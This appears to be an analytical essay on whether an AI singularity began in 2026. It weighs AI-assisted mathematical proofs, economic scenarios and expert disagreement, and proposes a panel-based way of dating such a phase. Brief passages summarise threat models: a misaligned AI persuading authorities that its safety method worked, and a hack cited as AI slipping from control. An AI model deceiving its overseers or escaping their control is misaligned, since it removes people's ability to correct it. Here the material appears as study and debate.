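The scenario is not evidence that the singularity has started, because it assumes much of what Clark was trying to show. It assumes that AI systems can repeatedly improve themselves and that businesses adopt them rapidly. By 2030 in the scenario, AI affects about half of the tasks of cognitive workers, such as programmers and accountants, and automates 90 percent of the cases it affects. No new cognitive tasks replace the automated ones, and unemployment reaches 11.9 percent. The model calculates what would follow from these assumptions without testing whether they are true.

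Anthropic's economists are more cautious than Clark's figure suggests. They present their scenarios as possibilities rather than forecasts, and the economist Anton Korinek told Axios that the next year or two will show how quickly AI improves and spreads. His colleague Peter McCrory accepts that standard economic models allow for something like the singularity if AI automates innovation. But he does not expect it on the timeline or scale that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has forecast, according to Fortune (2026). In August, the company asked more than 10,000 Americans what they expected from AI. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that the typical answers implied something close to the substantial scenario.

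### The mathematical results of October and November

Clark's best evidence came from mathematics, and more arrived after his lecture. By late November, outsiders had checked some of the new results but not others:

| Result | Announced | Status by late November |
|---|---|---|
| An improved upper limit on the cost of multiplying large matrices (OpenAI) | October | Independent mathematicians have written up the argument and extended it |
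| The Kakeya conjecture holds in every dimension (OpenAI) | 26 October | Proof public; no confirmation reported |
| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (OpenAI) | 26 October | Proof public; no confirmation reported |
| Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound (OpenAI) | 26 October | Five outside physicists are satisfied; the written proof is still secret |
| The Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge with Anthropic's Claude) | 20 November | Two outside organisations have endorsed it; nobody has fully explained it |
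| A fluid can reach infinite speed without an outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster) | 20 November | No outside check |
| VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, differ (Anthropic and OpenAI) | November | Rival claims; no confirmation reported |
| Six papers in mathematics and computer science (Google) | Autumn | No outside check |

The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of these, concerns how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. It had been unproven since 1859. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released his proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran several Lean checkers the next day and found every step valid.

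Lean cannot check whether the statement at the top of the code is the right one. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had yet announced a check of this. But the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which specialise in Lean proofs, had already endorsed the proof of the classical hypothesis, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). They could hardly have done so without reading the statement. Their endorsement does not cover the broader version that Alpöge also claims to have proved. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that he could not collect the official $1 million prize soon, because the rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of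 at least two years.

An earlier case shows why the wording of the statement matters. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that the equations for fluid motion can develop a mathematical singularity in finite time. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean code did not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen nevertheless thinks the code contains a real solution.

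The Yang–Mills result solves only half of its prize problem. Yang–Mills theory describes three of the four fundamental forces, and OpenAI's model proved that its equations are mathematically sound. The other half, the "mass gap", is still open, and the physicist Edward Witten guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of outside physicists approved the proof, but OpenAI convened the committee.

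#### Do the results show acceleration?

AI's mathematical achievements seemed to come faster and faster in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős. Navier–Stokes followed in September, hundreds of results in October, and the Riemann hypothesis in November. Forecasters were surprised. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. A group of forecasters with excellent records had given a 10 percent chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

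But steady progress could produce the same pattern. Famous open problems are slightly too hard for the best mathematicians so far. Suppose AI's mathematical ability starts at 50 and rises by 10 points a year, while the open problems start at a difficulty of 100, with twenty problems in every 10 points above that. AI would solve none for five years and then twenty a year. People would see a sudden surge of results, although AI had improved at a constant rate.

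Companies can also change the amount of computing power they use. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* cites a report that OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes involved $15 million and 10,000 AI systems. If companies spend more on mathematics, they will probably solve more problems even with the same models.

In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Stefan Bauschard (2026), who writes about AI and education, thinks the pattern of acceleration is clear enough. He notes that Anthropic had reported only a partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis in August, and that a claimed full proof followed three months later. He calls this gap "the real headline". The gap is striking, but one gap cannot show that later ones will be shorter.

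It is also hard to know how long people would have taken without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. Mathematicians are still checking the draft, but if it is correct, AI brought the proof forward by months rather than decades.

The results fit one part of Clark's definition well, because mathematicians are struggling to keep up. Alpöge warned that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out "might make zero sense", and the Yang–Mills committee does not claim to fully understand the proof it approved. But mathematics is only one field, and it is unusual because a computer can check the answers. Understanding AI suggests that the same systems might still struggle to plan a wedding.

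### Who said no, and why

When Business Insider asked several experts about Altman's claim in July, most rejected it, but for different reasons.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued that Altman did not believe his own claim. The month before, Altman had said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. This is a good argument if Altman meant recursive self-improvement, but it would not work against someone who meant only that progress was visibly speeding up.

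Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, rejected that kind of definition: "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." He could accept any data on the speed of AI progress and still deny that they showed a singularity.

Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and get their goals from people. But a singularity does not require AI to have its own goals. In Good's intelligence explosion, for example, people could tell the first machine to design a better one, and each machine could pass the instruction on to the next.

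Only James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, agreed with Altman. He cited the Hugging Face hack as evidence that AI had "slipped from our control". Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, drew the opposite conclusion from the same hack, pointing out that a person had launched the test, that OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards, and that people can still shut these systems down. Barrat and Marcus agree that control matters but disagree about how much of it people have lost. One could also argue about whether losing control briefly and then regaining it counts.

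Marcus also considered several other definitions. He wrote that people have not merged with AI and can still see some way into the future, and that AI is nowhere near Good's ultraintelligent machine. He thought current systems could do no more than two of the ten things on a list of what an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. He was right to complain that the executives had not defined the word. But he did not test whether AI progress is visibly accelerating, so someone could accept all his arguments and still think the perceptual definition applied.

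The sceptics may also have something at stake. Marcus took his list from a public bet he had made about AI's abilities. On the other side, the start of the singularity would confirm Barrat's long-standing warnings.

### Facts or words?

The last column of this table shows what each person would mainly have to argue about with someone who disagreed:

| Speaker | What the singularity seems to mean | Has it begun? | Main dispute |
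|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | AI is superhuman at many things | Yes | The word |
| Hassabis | A threshold still ahead | Not yet | Both |
| Altman | Unclear; perhaps AI that improves itself | Yes | The word, until he defines it |
| Stripe | A visible break in long-run trends | Yes, since 1 January | The word |
| Clark | AI speeds up science until people can hardly keep up | Yes, in its early stages | Facts: is science already faster? |
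| Barrat | People have lost control of AI | Yes | Facts: how much control is left? |
| Russell | AI does much of its own research | No | Facts: how much does it do? |
| Yampolskiy | Something more than rapid progress | No | The word |
| Agrawal | AI has purposes of its own | No | The word |
| Huang | A speculative idea | Dismisses the question | The word |
| Marcus | Several things, including loss of control and superintelligence | No | Both |

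Many of these people could therefore agree about AI and still disagree about whether the singularity has begun. Yampolskiy could accept every figure in Stripe's letter, and Stripe could accept that AI has no purposes of its own. Clark and Russell disagree less than they seem to, because Clark does not claim that AI already does most of its own research.

The experts' denial is weak evidence that the acceleration is not yet undeniable, because Business Insider asked them about the singularity, not the acceleration, and Yampolskiy's answer takes rapid progress for granted. In September, Telling the Future, a newsletter on forecasting, expressed uncertainty about whether humanity was approaching a singularity, but the same essay described AI as impressively capable and perhaps close to improving itself without supervision.

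These answers also do not show that the denial is persistent. The experts spoke within days of Altman's remark, months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and some may have changed their minds since. Four of the five did not agree with Altman, but a journalist chose whom to ask, so this does not mean that 80 percent of experts disagree with him.

The better reason to think the acceleration is still deniable is that an informed person can look at the measurements and reasonably doubt that AI progress *keeps* getting faster. That doubt would still be reasonable even if Russell, Yampolskiy and Agrawal all announced that the singularity had begun.

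## How to decide when such a phase has begun

The claims of 2026 were hard to settle partly because the people who made them did not say who should judge them, on what evidence or when. A definition can settle such a claim only if different people who apply it get the same answer. This agreement is hard to reach with either perceptual or quantitative definitions, for different reasons.

### Five ways to compare the definitions

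The table compares the perceptual definition with two of the thresholds discussed earlier: world output growing by 30 percent a year, and AI progress becoming twice as fast.

| Question | Perceptual definition | Output grows by 30% a year | AI progress becomes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it capture what people mean? | Yes, if they mean a period of visible change | Yes, if they mean a transformed economy | Partly |
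| Would two judges agree? | Often not | Yes, once the figures are final | Only if they use the same index and the same earlier period |
| How early does it respond? | A year or more after the acceleration starts | Probably years later | Within months, for people inside the company |
| Can someone game it? | Yes, by timing releases | Hardly | Yes, by training models for the tests |
| Does it work when progress is hidden? | No | Only if the hidden system earns money | Only for people with access to unreleased models |

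No definition is best in every respect. Judges can easily agree on whether output grew by 30 percent because that question leaves out most of what people mean by the singularity. Asking whether an acceleration is undeniable comes closer to that meaning, but judges would find it much harder to agree on the answer.

A numerical threshold doesn't guarantee agreement either. The estimates of Anthropic's speed-up, for example, fell on both sides of 2, so two honest judges could have disagreed about whether the company had passed a threshold of 2.

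Companies might want to game a definition in either direction. A company that wants to impress investors could save up six months of results and publish them in a single week, while one that fears regulation could spread the same results over two years. Either tactic could change what the public sees without noticeably changing world output.

### Which test cases each definition gets wrong

Counting a definition's errors requires knowing whether AI progress is really accelerating in the strict sense, with doubling times that shrink. A "miss" means that progress is accelerating but the definition is not met, and a "false alarm" means that the definition is met but progress is not accelerating.

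| Case | Really accelerating? | Perceptual definition | Output threshold | Doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many releases | No | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Hidden laboratory | Yes | Miss | Miss | Correct, but only insiders know |
| Steady exponential | No | Correct, or a false alarm if growing yearly gains count as acceleration | Possible false alarm | Correct |
| Plateau | No | Correct | Possible false alarm | Correct |
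| Divided experts | Yes | Miss, if the doubters have good reasons | Late | Correct, once the pace has doubled |

The perceptual definition misses two cases by design, because it requires people to be able to see the acceleration. These misses are errors only if the goal is to know what is happening inside the laboratories.

The output threshold can give a false alarm during a plateau because economic growth lags behind advances in AI. Suppose one system far surpasses people in 2035 and nothing better follows. Companies might take ten years to adopt it everywhere, and growth could pass 30 percent during those years even though AI progress had stopped.

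The doubled-pace definition does best in the table, but it would fail a sixth case. If the pace doubled in 2030 and then stayed constant until 2050, the definition would count all twenty years as a singularity, although progress accelerated only at the start. The best score on Epoch AI's index has followed much the same pattern since 2024.

### Could the decisive events come before output moves?

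Being late is a worse fault than giving a false alarm if the delay leaves no time to act. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argued that this could happen to anyone who watches world output. For Daniel Kokotajlo, who researches the future of AI, the date that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. He argues roughly as follows:

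1. More capable AI could cause both faster economic growth and a point of no return.
2. Different abilities may cause the two, and each may take a different time to have its effect.
3. Anyone who expects them to arrive together therefore has to show that both the abilities and the delays match.

He gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first. To speed up the whole economy, companies have to design and test new products, build factories and compete with established firms. Winning a political struggle or a war can be quicker. AI also has to be cheaper than workers before it can replace many of them, while a political faction could benefit from a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI to themselves, in which case it would never be used in the wider economy.

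If the method meant to make an AI system safe had failed and left it with harmful goals, the system might only have to persuade the authorities that the method had worked, rather than seize power. Many respected people would probably already be telling them the same thing.

Kokotajlo also offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and people elsewhere could do little to reverse this. World output was still roughly on its old trend, and its growth did not speed up much until around 1850. He warns against relying on this analogy, which is loose because the conquerors were people and their advantage took centuries to build.

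The argument shows that output is an unreliable warning, but not that the point of no return will come before growth speeds up. Kokotajlo says it could also come years after, though he thinks most of the risk lies in cases where it comes before. In a later review of his essay, he reported that Paul Christiano was not convinced, because Christiano expects AI products to have such short development cycles that companies can deploy them and speed up the economy before much better versions exist. A commenter, Matthew Barnett, supported Kokotajlo's argument by noting that major technologies such as steam engines and computers can reduce output at first, because reorganising is costly for companies.

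In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the two kinds of definition give very different results. Weaker AI systems become extremely profitable, and the plainly accelerating pace of research alarms everyone. But companies take years to deploy the technology widely, so output stays on trend until after the point of no return. Growth then jumps from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without stopping at 30. People who waited for the output threshold would have had no warning, even though the perceptual definition would have been met years earlier.

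His own proposal also relies on what people notice. He would call a takeoff slow to the extent that five conditions hold in the period before the point of no return:

- Smaller failures come first, and people can learn from them.
- The leading AI systems differ from one another.
- People are very worried about AI.
- Many projects share the lead.
- The world has become strange, with many important things happening fast.

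He admits that this definition is imprecise, but he would rather work hard to sharpen it than use a precise one that misses what matters.

#### What output has in its favour

Economic output is a useful measure because it is hard to fake and covers the whole economy. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, relied on both advantages in a 2025 interview (Patel, *Satya Nadella*). He dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%."

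World economic growth is far harder to fake than a benchmark score, which a company can raise by training a model on similar questions. In a world economy of about $100 trillion, faking a rise in growth from 3 to 10 percent would require fabricating $7 trillion of goods and services in the records of many countries in one year. Growth of 10 percent would also show that AI was useful for more than programming and mathematics.

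Honest errors in the figures would not matter much either. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024), the agency's revisions changed US quarterly growth rates for 2019 to 2023 by an average of 0.3 percentage points. That is much smaller than the difference between 3 and 10 percent growth.

The choice of threshold matters much more. Suppose the world's economic growth rate starts at 3 percent and doubles every three years. It reaches Nadella's 10 percent after about five years and the usual threshold for explosive growth, 30 percent, after about ten. Two people who agree that output is the right measure could still disagree by about five years on when the singularity began.

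Nadella's argument is good if the question is whether AI has made the world richer. It doesn't answer Kokotajlo's question of whether people still have time to prevent a disaster. Kokotajlo considers the market value of leading AI companies a better guide than economic output. Market value certainly responds faster, but it reflects what investors expect, and they can be wrong.

### How forecasters settle vague questions

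People who run forecasting questions face the same problem, because someone eventually has to decide who was right. They have tried panels, checklists and individual judges.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a question that a panel would settle. The institute asked its panelists how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of them will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

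- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that the panel will agree before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. These forecasts depend on when the panel recognizes AGI as well as when it is built. A panelist who expects AGI in 2035, but expects most colleagues to accept it only in 2040, should answer 2040. A secret AGI would not count, because the system has to be on sale.

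An earlier question to the same panel shows how easily such questions can be badly worded. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objected that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI. If so, panelists who expected less progress had no suitable option.

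A different problem, raised in a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, is that readers could easily mistake the answers for probabilities. Someone who is 99 percent sure that 30 percent of the panel will choose "slow" should answer 30, and so should someone who is only 51 percent sure.

#### Checklists

The forecasting site Metaculus uses a checklist to decide when the first "weakly general" AI has arrived. A single system must pass a kind of Turing test by seeming human in conversation, answer Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), and explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

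In late October 2026, weeks after OpenAI published its model's mathematical papers, the question was still open on Metaculus, where forecasters gave a median date of September 2027. Their range of likely dates began on 23 September 2026, about a month earlier, which suggests some of them thought a system might already qualify. Companies may have little reason to demonstrate that their best model can play an old video game.

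The checklist also has the opposite weakness, because a developer could train one model on exactly these four tasks, and it could pass without being general in any interesting sense. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* concerns whether a harder Metaculus question has the same problem. Traders, who bet play money, put the chance that it does at 76 percent. Only seven people had traded, though, and the market's creator will resolve it based on whether the winning system feels like AGI.

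Even with a checklist, someone has to judge whether the criteria have been met. Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* accepts either a direct demonstration or a "confident credible statement by its developers", so a company can settle the question by making a believable claim about its own product. In disputed cases, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote.

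#### One person's judgment

Many Manifold questions depend on their creator's judgment to resolve. *How many years until the singularity?* closes when a self-improving AI "outpowers the combined might of human civilization", and its creator promised to try to close it then. One trader asked what would happen if the AI was that powerful but people kept control of it, making it "a superhuman pet". The answer was that the question requires a runaway singularity, which the original wording did not mention.

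Manifold's *Will there be an intelligence explosion before 2035?* instead requires "strong evidence", such as breakthroughs that a broad consensus of experts regards as near-superintelligence. A brief leap followed by a plateau does not count. But people can then disagree about which experts to trust. When Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* required the agreement of "industry experts", a trader refused to bet on those terms because such experts "are biased". The creator of Manifold's *AI Singularity Props* let an AI search the web and settle each bet, which removes the human judge's bias but introduces any bias the AI has.

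#### When money is at stake

Disputes over wording become more serious when people bet real money. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes how traders on the site Polymarket bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He appeared in a jacket that most news organisations did not call a suit, though some began to over the following months. The people who voted on the outcome changed sides several times before they settled on "no". A question that depends on the word "undeniable" will be harder to judge than one that depends on "suit".

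A precise rule is easier to manipulate if it relies on a single source. Another Polymarket question, on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the deadline, the map falsely showed the town as captured, and Polymarket paid those who had bet on its capture. The institute said the change was unapproved and dismissed a member of staff. Defining the singularity by one index would give people a similar reason to tamper with the index, or to train a model specifically to score well on it.

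Kalshi, another site for real-money bets, settled a question about the Oscars' television audience using a preliminary figure that turned out to be wrong. It had promised to settle the question when a major news source published the figure. *The New York Times* published one within minutes and a higher one the next day, but Kalshi kept to the first.

### How economists date recessions

Recessions are a vaguely defined economic phase, and the United States has dated them for almost a century. A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a research organisation outside the government, decides when they begin and end. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as "a significant decline in economic activity" that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months.

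The committee therefore judges depth, breadth and duration. It looks mainly at six monthly series: personal income without government transfers, two measures of employment, consumer spending, industrial production, and sales in manufacturing and trade. It gives them no fixed weights. A downturn must meet all three criteria to some degree, but a very strong result on one can make up for a weak result on another. The 2020 recession lasted only two months, but the committee counted it because the fall was so deep and widespread.

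A popular and much simpler rule defines a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling output. Anyone can apply it on the day the figures come out, without a committee.

The two methods gave different answers in 2022. Output fell in the first quarter, and before the next figures came out, Financial Advisor's *There's No U.S. Recession Until An Obscure Panel Of Eggheads Says It* reported that trackers of economic activity pointed to another fall. The economist Jeffrey Frankel, whose web page *Business Cycle Dating Committee* collects his writing on the subject, argued on 21 June that the figures due on 28 July would not mean the country was in recession. Those figures showed a second fall, so the country was in recession by the popular rule, but the committee made no announcement.

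More than two years later, the Bureau of Economic Analysis revised growth in the second quarter of 2022 from −0.6 percent to +0.3 percent. It was the only quarter from 2019 to 2023 in which a revision turned a decline into growth. With the revised figure, the rule no longer indicated a recession, and Axios' *About that 2022 "technical recession"* (2024) called the earlier result "a statistical illusion". NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* still lists February 2020 as the most recent peak, so the committee never dated a recession in 2022.

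People who used the rule got an answer within a month of the quarter's end, but it later turned out to be wrong. The committee avoided that mistake. But because it announces recessions and not their absence, people in August 2022 couldn't tell whether its silence meant "no" or "not yet".

The rule can also miss recessions. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Is the U.S. economy in a recession* (2022) notes that output did not fall for two consecutive quarters in 2001. In 2008, the figures available at the time did not show two such quarters either, though later revisions did. The committee recognised both recessions from other evidence.

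#### The price of being right

The committee has not changed a date since its creation in 1978, because it waits until it has no doubt and the agencies have made their usual revisions. It has announced the start of each recession 4 to 12 months late. The average delay is about 7 months for the start of a recession and about 15 months for the end.

Some recessions are shorter than the committee's delay in announcing them. The one that began in July 1990 ended in March 1991, a month before the committee announced its start. The 2020 recession had also ended before it was announced, and the 2001 recession ended in the month of the announcement.

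The committee also has to distinguish the direction of change from the current level. A recession ends when activity starts to rise, even if people are still much worse off than before. US employment did not return to its level before the 2007–2009 recession until May 2014, nearly five years after the recession ended. AI could cause the opposite confusion, because progress could still be very fast after it had stopped accelerating.

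The parallel is limited because the committee can compare each downturn with many earlier ones, but nobody has seen a confirmed singularity. AI researchers also have no agreed unit of capability, while economists agree fairly well on how to count jobs. A panel on AI would therefore have to make more choices in advance and should expect more objections to them.

### A combined definition

The Manifold market *5-Year Super-Exponential Intelligence Explosion by 2040?* combines numerical tests with human judgment. It requires at least five years of shrinking doubling times, driven largely by AI's own work. An exponential curve fitted to the early part of the period must also underestimate progress in the later part. A "reasonable and well‑informed observer" would have to agree that this had happened, and the market's creator decides borderline cases. However, five years is a long time to wait,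 and one person's judgment is a weak way to settle disputes.

The recession committee suggests a better version:

1. **Measures.** An independent body names five measures and their scales in advance. They could be Epoch AI's index, METR's time horizon counted in doublings, the growth of algorithmic efficiency, a set of tasks that only people can mark, and the scores of unreleased models.
2. **Test.** On at least three of the five, progress must be faster in the latest year than in the year before, and faster in that year than in the one before it.
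3. **Panel.** A panel then votes on whether an informed person could still reasonably deny that progress is accelerating. Three-quarters must say no.
4. **Dates.** The panel works out afterwards when the acceleration began and when the public evidence first made it undeniable. The singularity starts on the second date.

Using several measures reduces false alarms. Suppose the pace of progress varies at random from year to year. The rates for three years can fall in six orders, only one of which rises each year, so a single measure has a 1 in 6 chance of rising twice in a row by luck. If the five measures are independent, the chance that at least three of them do so is about 3.5 percent. The true chance would be higher because real measures overlap, since they test the same models in similar ways. Even so, a company would have to distort three measures instead of one to cause a false alarm.

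If progress accelerates inside a company from March 2029 but nobody outside can see it until January 2030, the panel records both dates and counts January 2030 as the start of the singularity. Recording both dates depends on outside evaluators being able to test unreleased models, as METR did at Anthropic.

Choosing the panelists would be the most contentious part. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about whether AI will transform society rest largely on beliefs about history and technological change, such as how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and not on technical knowledge. It therefore argues for a broader idea of who counts as an expert. A panel should include economists and historians as well as computer scientists, and exclude anyone who owns shares in an AI company. Its task would be easier than that of the people in these disputes, because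 it would judge what has already happened. Panelists should give their own views and not predict one another's votes, to avoid the confusion over the Forecasting Research Institute's question.

The evidence available in late 2026 would probably not pass the test. Anthropic's unreleased models appeared to show a second speed-up, but Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizon did not.

#### Too late for a warning

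The main drawback of the combined definition is delay. If an acceleration starts in January 2030, the test requires results from both 2030 and 2031. If the panel then takes seven months, the recession committee's average for announcing a start, it reports in the summer of 2032. On the roughly four-year timetable of Tom Davidson's model, that would leave people about 17 months before AI became significantly superhuman.

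The panel could act faster in extreme cases, as the recession committee did when it announced the start of the 2020 recession after only four months because the collapse was so large. If the pace of AI progress rose tenfold within three months on all five measures, the panel would not need two full years of data. It would still have to wait if the acceleration were less dramatic.

Someone who has to prepare for the phase should therefore not wait for the panel. If preparing costs $1 billion and would prevent a $20 billion loss in a real acceleration, it is worthwhile as soon as the chance of a real acceleration exceeds 5 percent. At that point, almost any informed person could still reasonably deny that the acceleration is real.
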